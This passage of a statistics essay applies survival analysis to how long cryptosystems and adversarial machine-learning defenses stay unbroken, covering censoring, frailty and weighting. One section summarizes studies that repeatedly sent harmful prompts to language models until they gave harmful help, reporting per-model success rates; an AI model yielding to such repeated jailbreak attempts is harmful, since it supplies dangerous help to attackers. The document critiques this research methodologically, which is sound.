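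By the end of the first round, attackers had broken 21 of the 69 systems. In January 2019 NIST selected 28 of the remaining 48 for a second round and dropped the other 20. By 1 November 2023, attackers had broken 10 of the 28 selected systems and 2 of the 20 dropped ones. NIST had called security the most important factor in its evaluation, but on these figures a random selection would have done better, and selecting the 20 dropped systems would have done better still.

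However, the breaks were not independent. One paper broke four systems that all used rank-based codes, and another broke two closely related systems, LEDAkem and LEDApkc. Counting each of these groups as one system with one break makes the difference smaller. The two breaks among the dropped systems also came from a single paper, so one could argue for counting those once as well.

| How to count the breaks | Selected by NIST | Dropped by NIST | Probability of so many in the selected group by luck |
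|---|---|---|---|
| Every system separately | 10 of 28 (36%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4% |
| Rank-based and LEDA systems once each | 6 of 24 (25%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 19% |
| The two dropped systems once as well | 6 of 24 (25%) | 1 of 19 (5%) | 9% |

The last column assumes that the breaks fell on the systems at random. Bernstein's test, which is built differently and assumes the systems are independent, puts the probability below 1%, but Bernstein warns that they are obviously correlated. None of the three counts is clearly right. Counting systems that broke together as one, but counting those that have held together separately, makes the selected group look safer than it should. Twelve of the 28 selected systems are based on lattices, another branch of mathematics, and none of them had broken. Counting those twelve as one would raise the selected group's break rate to 6 of 13, and the dropped group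 would need the same treatment. The difference between the groups is suggestive at best.

If the difference is real, one possible explanation comes from Bernstein, a critic of NIST's process. He proposes that NIST put more weight on speed than on security, and that faster systems tend to be less secure. NIST would then have selected weaker systems without meaning to. Both parts are hypotheses, and NIST's records make them hard to check. The agency described three of the dropped systems as too inefficient, which fits the first part, but did not explain how it decided to drop the other 17.

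Bernstein also considers whether being selected drew cryptanalysts (people who try to break cryptosystems) to the 28 selected systems, leaving the other 20 unexamined. An attack on a family of signature systems gives a small sign of this. The family included one selected system, GeMSS, and two dropped ones, DualModeMS and Gui, but the attackers worked out numerical examples only for GeMSS. The two breaks in the dropped group also fit this idea. They came from a paper about one kind of design mistake in the encryption systems submitted to NIST, so they may have resulted from a general search rather than from anyone singling out the dropped systems.

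However, many of the dropped systems received more testing than a list of papers naming them would suggest, which weakens the attention explanation. NIST wanted to keep a variety of approaches while reducing the number of systems, so it often dropped a system that closely resembled one it kept. Gravity-SPHINCS, for example, was very similar to SPHINCS+, which NIST selected. Someone who attacks the kept system also learns a good deal about the dropped one, and the attack on GeMSS applied to DualModeMS and Gui as well.

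Both explanations could be true, and the counts are too small to separate them. Attention alone could make a good decision by NIST look bad. In Bernstein's example, attackers later break six more of the dropped systems and none of the selected ones. The dropped group would then have 8 breaks out of 20, or 40%, against 36% for the selected group, and NIST's choice would look slightly better than chance. Bernstein's count stops in November 2023, and later attacks could shift the comparison either way. For example, a good enough attack on lattices could break many of the selected systems at once. Bernstein suggests studying how cryptanalysts spent their time, which would test the attention explanation without waiting for more breaks.

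The rules of a competition can also steer attackers toward one kind of attack. These systems are meant to withstand quantum computers, yet none of the breaks Bernstein counted came from a quantum attack. Under NIST's minimum, an attacker could succeed with fewer than about 2<sup>128</sup> operations on an ordinary computer or fewer than about 2<sup>64</sup> on a quantum computer. For almost all of the submissions, the best known attacks were closer to the first limit, so cryptanalysts had more reason to work on non-quantum attacks.

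In 2020, a group of cryptanalysts published a faster non-quantum attack on lattices and estimated that a quantum version would beat earlier quantum attacks over a range of sizes that matters in practice. But they stressed that their work did not invalidate the security levels claimed under NIST's rules. According to Bernstein, years passed before anyone published a concrete analysis of the computing resources the quantum version would need.

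## Standard methods for unfinished lifetimes

Bernstein counted how many cryptosystems had been broken by a single date, which was reasonable because NIST had posted all 69 submissions in the same year. Machine learning defenses are published continually, so at any time some have been public for a month and others for ten years. A count of broken and unbroken defenses ignores that difference. Survival analysis uses the age of each defense as well as whether it has been broken.

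### Ten invented defenses

Suppose attackers broke four of ten hypothetical defenses, at 3, 6, 8 and 14 months after publication. The other six were still unbroken when observation ended, at 10, 12, 24, 30, 36 and 36 months, so their lifetimes are right-censored. The problem is to estimate what share of such defenses lasts at least two years.

Six of the ten defenses never broke, but the share surviving to 24 months is 60% only if the two last seen at 10 and 12 months would have lasted that long, which nobody knows. The shortcuts that failed for the light bulbs give figures that are too low here as well. Leaving out those two defenses gives 50%, and counting every censored defense as broken on the day observation ended gives 40%.

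Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard solution in 1958. For each age when a defense broke, their method takes the defenses that were unbroken and under observation just before and calculates the share that got past that age. It then multiplies the shares together.

| Age at break | Unbroken and under observation just before | Share that got past | Kaplan–Meier estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
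| 3 months | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 6 months | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 8 months | 8 | 7/8 | 0.70 |
| 14 months | 5 | 4/5 | 0.56 |

After the break at 8 months, seven defenses remain. One leaves observation unbroken at 10 months and another at 12. The estimate doesn't fall when they leave, but only five defenses are still under observation when one breaks at 14 months, so that break lowers the estimate by a fifth instead of a seventh, to 0.56. Nothing breaks after that, so the estimate stays at 0.56 until the last observation at 36 months. The two-year estimate is therefore 56%.

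The quantity estimated here is the survival function, S(t), which is the probability that a defense lasts beyond age t. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of it is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each age up to t at which something broke. In each factor, d is the number of defenses that broke at that age and n is the number still unbroken and under observation just before. The method relies on the assumption that defenses leaving observation have the same prospects as those that stay, which *Survival Analysis Part I* calls uninformative censoring.

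The hazard is the rate at which defenses break at a given age, among those still unbroken at that age. In the table it is one in ten at 3 months and one in five at 14 months, but estimates based on single breaks vary too much to be useful. Dividing the number of breaks by the total time the ten defenses were observed unbroken gives a steadier estimate. There were four breaks in 179 months, or about 2.2% a month.

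The survival function can only fall or stay level as defenses age, while the hazard can go up or down. If the hazard falls with age, a defense that has lasted three years is less likely to break in the next year than a new one. If the hazard is constant, the two are equally likely to break in the next year.

### When there is no median

The median survival time is the age at which the Kaplan–Meier estimate falls to 0.5. For a large group of breast cancer patients, *Tutorial on survival modeling with applications to omics data* gives a median of 10.8 years. The estimate for the ten defenses never falls below 0.56, so their median should be reported as "more than 36 months".

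With only ten defenses, even the final estimate of 0.56 is uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, so the same data could easily come from a population in which most defenses break within three years.

The mean is harder to obtain than the median because it equals the whole area under the survival curve, and this curve stops at 36 months with more than half of the defenses unbroken. The restricted mean survival time avoids this problem by measuring the area only up to a chosen age. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to measure how many steps pass before a language model agent makes a claim that ends the episode, in episodes of at most 20 steps. For the ten defenses, the area up to 36 months is 23.8, so a defense stays unbroken for an average of 23.8 of its first 36 months.

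The alternative is to assume a shape for the part of the curve that nobody has observed. If the hazard is constant, four breaks in 179 months give a mean lifetime of 179 divided by 4, or about 45 months. None of these defenses has been observed for that long, so the estimate is partly a forecast.

### Counting only broken defenses

A table of survival times built from attack papers would include only the four broken defenses, which have a mean lifetime of 7.75 months. That is less than a third of the restricted mean of 23.8 months, even though the restricted mean stops counting at three years. A defense could have a long lifetime in this table only if it had been published long ago and broken late.

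Statisticians call this bias right truncation. Unbroken defenses are missing from the data, and the analyst may not know they exist, whereas right-censored data includes them with their current ages. The Kaplan–Meier method can't correct for this because its count of defenses under observation at each age would be wrong. The remedy is to start from a list of published defenses and look up which ones have been broken, instead of starting from the breaks.

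Ignoring age causes a different problem, even when the list is complete. Suppose every defense has a 20% chance of breaking in each year of its life, whenever it came out. Looking at three sets of these invented defenses on the same day would give the following averages:

| Age of the defenses | Still unbroken | Mean lifetime of the broken ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80% | 0.5 years |
| 5 years | 33% | 2.0 years |
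| 10 years | 11% | 3.3 years |

All three sets of defenses are equally strong, with a true mean lifetime of about 4.5 years, longer than any figure in the last column. Someone who looked only at the share still unbroken would wrongly conclude that recent defenses are much stronger than old ones. Looking only at the lifetimes of broken defenses would lead to the opposite error, since recent defenses seem to break within months while older ones lasted for years.

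Comparing the sets at the same age removes both illusions. In each set, 80% of the defenses remained unbroken for their first year, and a Kaplan–Meier curve for each would show this. Anyone claiming that defenses have improved since 2018 should therefore compare new defenses with the 2018 ones at the same age.

### Comparing two groups

Defenses with public code are easier to attack, so they might break sooner. To test this on the invented cohort, suppose five of the ten defenses have public code. Three of these broke, at 3, 6 and 8 months, and the other two were last seen unbroken at 24 and 36 months. Of the five without public code, only one broke, at 14 months.

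The log-rank test compares the number of breaks in each group with the number expected if the groups had the same hazard. At 3 months, five of the ten defenses under observation have public code, so the expected number of breaks in that group is 0.5. At 6 months it is four out of nine, at 8 months three out of eight, and at 14 months two out of five. These add up to about 1.7 expected breaks, but the group had three. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 19% of the time if the hazards were the same, so this is weak evidence that public code matters.

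Cox regression, which David Cox introduced in 1972, estimates the size of the difference as a hazard ratio, the hazard in one group divided by the hazard in the other at the same age. The ratio for this split is about 4, so at any age an unbroken defense with public code would be about four times as likely to break as one without. But with only four breaks, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 39. The data are compatible with public code making defenses last longer or break much sooner.

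Cox regression can also separate the effects of several factors, which a plain Kaplan–Meier curve can't do. For example, defenses with public code might also be more famous. With enough data, a researcher could estimate the effect of public code among equally famous defenses.

Basic Cox regression assumes that the hazard ratio is the same at every age. This assumption could easily fail for defenses. For example, public code might attract many attacks in the first few months and make little difference afterward. A single ratio would then be too low for new defenses and too high for old ones.

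Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) ran into this problem in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, a study of language models. After a model answered a question correctly, they sent it up to eight follow-up messages meant to talk it out of the answer. A lifetime ended with the first wrong answer. Across nine models and 36,951 turns, an abrupt change of content from one message to the next sharply raised the hazard, but the size of the effect changed during the conversation. On held-out conversations, the Cox models had a prediction error of about 0.34, compared with about 0.18 for models that assume a factor stretches or shrinks the whole lifetime. Li and colleagues still consider Cox regression useful for describing average effects.

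### How long secret software flaws stay secret

Ten defenses are enough to explain the methods but too few to learn much from. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, uses a larger dataset to study a related problem, how long zero-day vulnerabilities stay secret. A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw for which nobody has publicly released a fix. A private group, which the report calls BUSBY, provided data on 207 exploits, or pieces of code that take advantage of such flaws, from 2002 to 2016.

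Each exploit's lifetime ran from when BUSBY found the flaw to when somebody else made it public. Exploits whose flaws were still secret in March 2016 were right-censored.

The survival analysis used 127 of the 207 exploits. Sixty-three of those had become public and 64 had not. By the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a quarter of exploits became public within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter lasted beyond 9.53 years. The study's best-known result is an average life expectancy of 6.9 years.

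The first quartile, 1.51 years, is more reliable than the upper quartile, 9.53 years, because it comes from the early part of the curve, where many exploits were under observation. Only three were left by the start of the tenth year, and the upper quartile is the age at which one of them became public during that year. If that exploit had stayed secret, the estimated share of exploits still secret would have remained at about a third, and there would have been no upper quartile to report.

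The life expectancy of 6.9 years comes from an assumed constant hazard, not from the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The Kaplan–Meier curve never reached zero, so Ablon and Bogart had to assume a shape for the rest of it. They estimated the constant hazard at 0.145 a year, which gives a mean of 1/0.145, or 6.9 years. The area under their observed curve for the first ten years of life is only about 5.3 years. The remaining 1.6 years come from ages above ten, when only one exploit was still under observation.

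The assumption of a constant hazard is also doubtful. In the first year, 26 of the 127 exploits (about 20%) became public. The rate fell to 10 of 96 (about 10%) in the second year and was between 5% and 12% in each of the next five. Ablon and Bogart judged the hazard to be roughly constant because the uncertainty around these rates is wide, but they acknowledge that the model overestimates survival in the first two years. Their 95% interval for life expectancy, 5.39 to 8.84 years, assumes a constant hazard, so the real uncertainty is larger.

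This study also shows how severe right truncation can be in real data. Ablon and Bogart's yearly counts give a mean lifetime of about 2.3 years for the 63 exploits that became public, assuming each became public midway through its year. Someone who had collected only publicly known flaws would have gotten this figure, which is a third of the published life expectancy.

Ablon and Bogart left out 13 exploits whose flaws were in software that nobody maintained any longer, because survival analysis usually deals with things that are all expected to fail eventually. They also left out 21 whose flaws had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code for other reasons. All these exploits had stayed secret for some time, and the analysis could have included them as censored on the day the software was abandoned or rewritten. Leaving them out probably made secret flaws look shorter-lived. Anyone compiling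 data on defenses must also decide whether to exclude a defense whose code no longer runs or treat it as censored.

The study also gives a figure of 5.7%, which is easy to confuse with the hazard. Ablon and Bogart checked a whole stockpile of exploits once a year, and 5.7% was the median share that had become public since the previous check. The stockpile contained exploits of all ages, including some in abandoned or rewritten software and others whose status was uncertain. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article on how the US government decides whether to disclose flaws, gave 5.7% as the risk of independent discovery within one year. That is the right figure for someone who owns such a stockpile, but it greatly understates the risk to a newly found flaw, since about 20% of the exploits in the survival analysis became public in their first year.

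Ablon and Bogart also used the log-rank test and Cox regression to look for kinds of flaws that stay secret longer. They found no statistically significant differences. Flaws in open-source software, for example, had a hazard ratio of 1.09 compared with flaws in closed-source software, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 1.82. After adjustment for the type of flaw, the type of exploit and the platform, the ratio rose to 1.93, with an interval from 0.79 to 4.67. The change is hard to interpret because platform and source type largely overlap, with all the Windows software being closed-source. With only 63 exploits that became public, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and a table of defenses with thirty breaks would be even more likely to miss one.

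### A median of two attempts

Researchers have also used survival analysis to test language models. In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) sent 60 harmful prompts from a public collection, word for word, to three small models: Llama 3.2, Phi-3 Mini and Qwen 3. Each prompt got up to ten attempts per model, each in a new conversation. A lifetime, counted in attempts instead of months, ended when the model gave harmful help. If it hadn't done so after ten attempts, the lifetime was censored.

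| Model | Prompts unanswered after 5 attempts | Prompts unanswered after 10 attempts | Reported median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 92% | 90% | 2 attempts |
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% | 2 attempts |
| Qwen 3 | 97% | 93% | 6 attempts |

The reported medians can't be Kaplan–Meier medians. A median of 2 attempts would mean that at most half the prompts were still unanswered after the second attempt, but 92% of Llama's and 57% of Phi-3's were still unanswered after the fifth. Phi-3's real median is somewhere from 6 to 10 attempts, where its curve crosses 50%. Llama's and Qwen's curves never fell to 50%, so their medians should be listed as "more than 10".

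The figures appear to be medians of the successful attacks alone. This is fairly clear from the results for misinformation, one of three categories of 20 prompts in Topol. Llama gave harmful help on only one of those 20 prompts, some time after the fifth attempt, and its reported median for the category is 7, so that prompt must have succeeded on the seventh attempt. The other 19 prompts failed ten times each and had no effect on the figure.

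According to Topol's note to the table, a dash replaces the median when more than half of the lifetimes are censored. By that rule, Llama and Qwen should both have a dash in their overall results, but the only dash is for a category in which Qwen answered no prompts. Li and colleagues handled the same situation better by reporting a group's median as "7.8+" or "8.0+" when it was close to their limit of eight turns, so readers know that the true value may be higher.

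This is right truncation again, and it hides the main difference between the models. Llama and Phi-3 appear equally weak, with 2 attempts each, although Llama resisted 54 of the 60 prompts and Phi-3 only 29. Topol repeats the mistake in the text, giving 7 and 8 attempts as the median survival times of Llama and Qwen on misinformation prompts, even though at least 85% of those prompts never succeeded against either model.

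Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful, so the survival percentages depend on its accuracy. In a separate check, that judge disagreed with human labels in 17% of cases. Errors can matter more in this design than in a test with one attempt, because a single false alarm in ten attempts ends a lifetime. But false alarms can't have been common with Qwen, since only 4 of its 60 prompts were recorded as successful.

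Topol's log-rank tests avoid the problem with the medians because they use all 60 prompts for each model, including the censored ones. Phi-3 differed clearly from each of the other two models, and differences that large would arise by chance less than 0.01% of the time. The tests showed no clear difference between Llama and Qwen.

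## Why unequal attention defeats the standard methods

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that defenses that leave the data have the same future risk of being broken as those that stay. When they don't, statisticians call the censoring informative, because leaving is then evidence about the unobserved rest of a defense's lifetime.

*A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes how this happens in medicine. Researchers measure how long patients keep taking a drug. Patients whose drug isn't working well are more likely to stop taking it, and also more likely to move to another hospital, where the researchers lose track of them. The patients who remain are the ones doing well, so the researchers overestimate how long patients keep taking the drug.

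### How much informative censoring can matter

Some defenses probably leave the data in a similar way. If a repaired version counts as a new defense, observation of the old version may end on the day of the repair. Inventors are likely to repair defenses they have begun to doubt, so the versions that leave would be weaker than the ones that stay. Most defenses, though, leave because data collection stopped when they were still young. That is harmless unless recent defenses are stronger or weaker than older ones were at the same age.

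Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent Competing Risks and Summary Survival Curves*, calculated how large the error can get. In one of their examples, five equal groups have death rates from 1 to 5, and about two-thirds of the lifetimes are censored. When 20% of the population is still alive, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 31% if the groups with the highest death rates also leave the study fastest, and 9% if they leave slowest. Slud and Rubinstein found large errors only when censoring was heavy and strongly linked to the death rate. In data on 167 prostate cancer patients, adjusting for eight recorded risk factors moved the estimate by no more than 0.6 percentage points. But censoring is usually heavy for defenses, so the error may not be that small for them.

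Nobody can check the assumption from the survival data alone. Suppose each defense has an age at which somebody would break it and an age at which it would leave observation. The data record only the earlier of the two. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that a model in which the two ages are unrelated can reproduce any such records exactly, and so can infinitely many models in which they are related. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the censoring is uninformative.

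The choice between these models can greatly change the survival estimate. Tsiatis worked out an example with two linked causes of death. With the weaker of its two links, 37% of individuals would survive the first ten time units if only one of the causes existed. The standard calculation gives 14%, even with unlimited data.

Statisticians can still put limits on the survival rate. Two-year survival for the ten invented defenses is 40% if the two that left early broke right after leaving and 60% if both lasted the full two years, so the true rate lies between those figures. Peterson published general bounds of this kind in 1976.

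Slud and Rubinstein narrowed such bounds by assuming a limit on how much the hazard differs between those that leave observation and those that stay. Suppose that, at any age, a defense that has left is between half and twice as likely to break as one still under observation. Their formula then gives a two-year survival of between 53% and 58% for the ten. That range is tiny compared with the uncertainty from having only ten defenses, but neglect can cause a much larger error.

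### Observed but never attacked

A defense that nobody attacks stays in the data. Whenever another defense breaks, the neglected one counts among those that could have broken and didn't, so it raises the number under observation without adding to the number of breaks. This can happen even when the censoring is uninformative. The survival curve can accurately estimate how long defenses last before somebody publicly breaks them and still be a poor measure of how strong they are.

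Reliability engineers have a model that separates the two. Esary and Marshall (1973), in *Shock Models and Wear Processes*, studied devices that fail under a series of random shocks, such as voltage spikes. For a defense, the shocks are attacks. Let a be the number of competent attacks it receives per year, and p the chance that each one succeeds. The hazard is then

hazard = a × p

This follows from counting attacks. If they arrive at random at a steady rate, the number in t years has a Poisson distribution with mean at. A defense survives k attacks with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. Finkelstein (2007) calls the probability of surviving every shock an important problem in safety assessment. Here it comes from averaging over all possible values of k:

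S(t) = Σ e<sup>−at</sup> (at)<sup>k</sup>/k! × (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> = e<sup>−apt</sup>

The final formula contains a and p only as a product, so very different defenses can have the same survival curve.

| Defense | Attacks per year (a) | Chance each succeeds (p) | Hazard per year | Unbroken after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and strong | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 74% |
| Ignored and weak | 0.125 | 80% | 0.1 | 74% |

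After three years, the famous defense has probably faced about thirty attacks. If the ignored one is still unbroken, there is a 93% chance that nobody has attacked it. The next competent attack has a 1% chance of breaking the famous defense and an 80% chance of breaking the ignored one.

Collecting more publication and break dates would not help, because even a million defenses of either kind would produce the same curve. Statisticians call a and p non-identifiable here, meaning that different values of them predict the same data. The model is crude, since real attackers differ in skill and learn from each other's failures, but making it more realistic would add unknowns without adding data.

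Comparing groups doesn't solve this problem either. In the invented cohort, defenses with public code had about four times the hazard of the others. They might have been attacked four times as often but been equally strong, or they might have been four times as easy to break but attacked equally often. Cox regression estimates the ratio of the two groups' products a × p, so any combination of differences in a and p that gives the same ratio fits equally well.

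### Leaving out the defenses that nobody attacked

It is tempting to drop the neglected defenses and analyze the rest. Suppose outsiders never attacked four of the six unbroken defenses in the cohort: those last seen at 10, 24 and 30 months, and one of the two last seen at 36 months. That leaves six. Three of these broke at 3, 6 and 8 months, one left unbroken at 12, one broke at 14, and one was still unbroken at 36. The Kaplan–Meier estimate at 36 months is now

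5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.25

With all ten defenses it was 0.56. One decision about which rows to keep has more than halved the estimate.

Attention bias makes the lower figure wrong too. If attackers chose defenses that looked flawed, for example, the four they ignored are probably stronger than the six they attacked.

Dropping the defenses that nobody attacked would cause a problem even if attackers had chosen their targets at random. Every broken defense stays in the data, because somebody must have attacked it, but an unbroken defense stays only if somebody attacked it before observation ended. The dropped defenses are therefore all unbroken, so removing them can only lower the survival estimate.

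We can say more firmly how many of the ten defenses a competent attacker could break. Four have been broken. Two were attacked and held, so we treat them as sound for now. We don't know whether the other four could be broken. Without further assumptions, between four and eight of the ten are breakable, or 40% to 80%. If the attackers might have missed something in the two that held, the upper limit is 100%.

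The gap between 40% and 80% is the share of defenses that nobody attacked. Adding defenses to the table would narrow it only if attackers had tried a larger share of them. The gap could be much wider for published image defenses. If attackers had tried 40 of the 1,652 candidate papers and broken 30, the breakable share could be anywhere from 2% to 99%.

An analyst can estimate a single break rate by assuming how breakable the unattacked defenses are. Attackers tried six of the ten defenses in the cohort and broke four. If the four they didn't try are equally breakable, the estimate for all ten is 67%. If those are half as breakable, it is 53%. The cohort contains no evidence that favors either assumption.

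### How neglect imitates hardening

The hazard can fall as defenses get older even if every defense is weak and none of them ever changes. A falling hazard therefore doesn't by itself show that the surviving defenses are strong, or that inventors have fixed their weak points.

Suppose that every defense in a large group has p = 0.9, so nearly any competent attack would break it. Half are popular and half are neglected. On average, attackers try each popular defense once a year and each neglected one once every twenty years. The hazard is a constant 0.9 a year for each popular defense and a constant 0.045 a year for each neglected one.

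| Age | Popular defenses still unbroken | Neglected defenses still unbroken | Hazard of the whole group, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | 100% | 0.47 |
| 1 year | 41% | 96% | 0.30 |
| 2 years | 17% | 91% | 0.18 |
| 3 years | 7% | 87% | 0.11 |

The group's hazard falls by more than three quarters in three years because the popular defenses break and drop out. By the end, about 93% of the survivors are neglected defenses, which are just as weak as when they appeared.

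The falling hazard still helps predict which defenses will appear in next year's attack papers. About 32% of these defenses break in their first year, but only 8% of three-year survivors break in their fourth, so young defenses are more likely to appear. However, the 8% is not a measure of how safe a survivor is to rely on, because it depends on attackers continuing to ignore the survivors. If a company puts one of them into a popular product and attackers begin trying it once a year, its hazard rises from 0.045 to 0.9.

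Suppose instead that attackers try every defense once a year but the defenses differ in strength, half with p = 0.9 and half with p = 0.045. The hazards are again 0.9 and 0.045, so every figure in the table stays the same. But a three-year-old survivor from this group has only about an 11% chance of falling to the next attack, compared with 90% in the neglected group. Two groups of defenses can therefore have identical survival curves even though a long record is excellent evidence of strength in one and no evidence of it in the other.

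Engineers met this problem long ago. Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, a reprint of a 1963 paper, studied air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jet airplanes. The combined records seemed to show a failure rate that fell with time, but each airplane had a constant rate, and the rates differed between airplanes. Proschan could see this because each airplane's system failed repeatedly and so had its own series of failure times, whereas a defense usually has one recorded break at most.

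In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) developed life tables for populations whose members differ in frailty, the statistical term for hidden differences in hazard. They concluded that standard methods, which ignore frailty, overestimate life expectancy and underestimate how fast individuals age. Similarly, each defense may become easier to break every year as attack methods improve, while the hazard of the group falls because the popular defenses have already been broken.

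The usual frailty models let statisticians allow for hidden differences in the hazard. In people, those differences reflect how easily each person dies, but in defenses they combine weakness with attention from attackers, so a defense may have a high hazard just because it is famous.

Hidden differences can also reverse a comparison between groups. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, showed that a disadvantaged population can appear to have lower death rates than an advantaged one at high ages, because its frailest members have already died. Suppose a second group of defenses is like the one in the table, except that attackers try its popular half twice a year instead of once. This group has about twice the original group's hazard when new (0.92 against 0.47), but about half at three years (0.05 against 0.11). A researcher comparing the two groups at three years would conclude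 that the more heavily attacked group was better made, although every defense in both has the same p.

### Defenses that seem immune

The survival curve for the ten invented defenses falls to 0.56 at 14 months and then stays flat until 36 months. The flat part could mean that some defenses will never break.

Medical statisticians have a standard tool for this. A cure model divides a population into people who will eventually have a relapse and people who never will. If π is the share who can relapse and S<sub>u</sub>(t) is the survival function for those people, the curve for everyone is

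S(t) = (1 − π) + π S<sub>u</sub>(t)

As t grows, S<sub>u</sub>(t) falls to zero and the curve levels off at 1 − π, the cured share. *Cure models in survival analysis*, a review by Amico and Van Keilegom (2017), traces this model to Boag in 1949 and Berkson and Gage in 1952, and illustrates it with data from 286 breast cancer patients. The curve for the cancer's spread to distant organs levels off at around 60% and stays flat for about 2,770 days, or seven and a half years.

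A cure model fitted to the ten defenses would put the immune share at roughly 56%. A defense never breaks if a × p is zero, which happens when either a or p is zero. The "immune" share would therefore combine defenses that no attack can break with defenses that no attacker will ever try. Four of the six unbroken defenses in the cohort were never attacked, so most of the supposed immunity could be neglect.

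The two kinds of immunity also differ in how long they last. A cured patient stays cured no matter how many doctors examine them, but a neglected defense with a serious flaw stops being immune as soon as someone competent tries to break it.

Cure models also need very long follow-up. Amico and Van Keilegom explain that observation has to continue past the longest lifetime a susceptible individual could have. Otherwise some people on the flat part of the curve are only late cases. For the neglected half of the group in the previous example, the average wait for a break is 1/0.045, or about 22 years, and adversarial machine learning hasn't existed long enough for follow-up of that length. The group's curve falls from 47% at three years to 43% at four, and with a few dozen defenses nobody could reliably distinguish that from a flat line.

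Sy and Taylor (2000) recommend cure models when there is good scientific or empirical evidence that some individuals are not susceptible. Doctors have such evidence for breast cancer. The closest equivalent for defenses is the mathematical proof that comes with a certified defense, which shows that no small enough change to an input can alter the model's answer. A cure model might be reasonable for a set of certified defenses if the threat model includes only changes that the proof covers. For other defenses, nobody has independent grounds for believing that an immune group exists.

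### Abandonment as a competing risk

Attackers can also lose interest in a defense they once attacked. Its code may stop running, the language model it protected may be withdrawn, or the field may move on. After that, a break is very unlikely.

In statistics, a competing risk is an event that prevents the one being studied. *Competing Risks* (Rodríguez, 2001) gives the example of women who start using an intrauterine device. Some accidentally become pregnant while using it, but that can no longer happen once the device has come out or been removed.

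Suppose that the two defenses last seen at 10 and 12 months left the data because researchers had abandoned them. Within two years, somebody had publicly broken 40% of the ten defenses, a figure that requires no assumption about what would have happened to the abandoned ones. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share that would have been broken if researchers had never abandoned any is 44%, but it is valid only if the two abandoned defenses had the same prospects as the others.

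Tsiatis's theorem applies here too, so nobody can test that condition with the dates alone. Abandoned defenses might be stronger than average, because researchers gave up after several groups failed to break them, or weaker, because researchers lost interest in defenses that never worked well and that nobody uses. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which recorded characteristics of each case can remove this limitation for some common types of model. An analyst would have to record those characteristics and also defend the conditions.

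In practice, there is also no announced date when attackers lose interest in a defense, as there is when an intrauterine device is removed. An analyst could use a proxy, such as the last date the code ran on current software. Without one, the abandoned defense remains in the table as if attackers were still trying to break it, and the analysis cannot distinguish abandonment from ordinary neglect.

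### Weighting by the chance of being attacked

If attackers prefer some kinds of defense to others, an analyst can try to compensate by giving more weight to the kinds they seldom attack. Suppose there are 20 defenses from leading conferences and 80 that exist only as preprints. Attackers attempt to break half of the conference defenses and a tenth of the preprints.

| Kind of defense | Published | Attacked | Broken | Weight of each attacked defense |
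|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Preprint only | 80 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

Of the 18 attacked defenses, 11 broke, or 61%. But each attacked preprint represents ten preprints, while each attacked conference defense represents only two. Weighting the defenses by these numbers gives (5 × 2 + 6 × 10)/100, or 70%. This method is called inverse-probability weighting because each weight is one divided by the probability of being attacked.

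*Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial* (Robins and Finkelstein, 2000) applied this idea to survival data. Many patients in the trial had stopped their treatment or switched to the other one, and Robins and Finkelstein treated them as censored on the day they did so. They then used records of each patient's changing health to adjust the Kaplan–Meier and Cox estimates, so that patients who stayed on their treatment also stood in for similar patients who hadn't. With this correction, they found evidence that one of the drugs, bactrim, improved survival.

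Weighting works only if the analyst has recorded everything that affects both who leaves and what would have happened to them. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* warns that researchers often lack the necessary information about the people who left. For defenses, some of this information is public whether or not anyone has attacked them, including the paper's conference, its citations and the state of its code. But some attackers choose a target because they can see that it is flawed, as Carlini did with AI-Guardian, and no database records how breakable a defense looks to an expert. Weighting by conference and citations would not remove the bias from those choices.

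Every kind of defense must also have some chance of being attacked, a condition statisticians call positivity. If attackers never try defenses whose code doesn't run, there are no attacked defenses of that kind to represent the rest. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* notes that the weights are then undefined, and that a larger sample cannot help if the probability is truly zero rather than the cases being absent from the sample by chance. The AutoAdvExBench researchers could not get 165 of their 211 defenses to work, so this problem could rule out weighting for most of the literature.

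Very small probabilities cause trouble too, because weighting makes a few cases represent many others. In *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization*, researchers tried to correct for the fact that doctors had ordered blood tests for only some patients with respiratory infections. For BNP, a test related to heart failure, 9.28% of the measured results were positive. Weighting raised the figure to 10.87%, but when the researchers capped the most extreme weights, it fell to 8.54%, below the uncorrected figure. In 626 cases the estimated chance of having the test was below 1%, and doctors had ordered it in just three of those. Whether the correction raised or lowered the figure depended on how the researchers handled a few heavily weighted patients, and a table of defenses would have far fewer cases.

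An analyst can at least find out how much the estimate depends on the missing information. Scharfstein and Robins (2002), in *Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring*, adjust for recorded factors and then vary the strength of any remaining link between censoring and failure. In the example with 100 defenses, if attackers can spot flaws, so that the defenses they ignore are half as breakable as attacked defenses of the same kind, the estimate drops from 70% to about 40%. Reporting both figures, with the assumption behind each, would be more useful than reporting only the 70%.

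### Looking for toads

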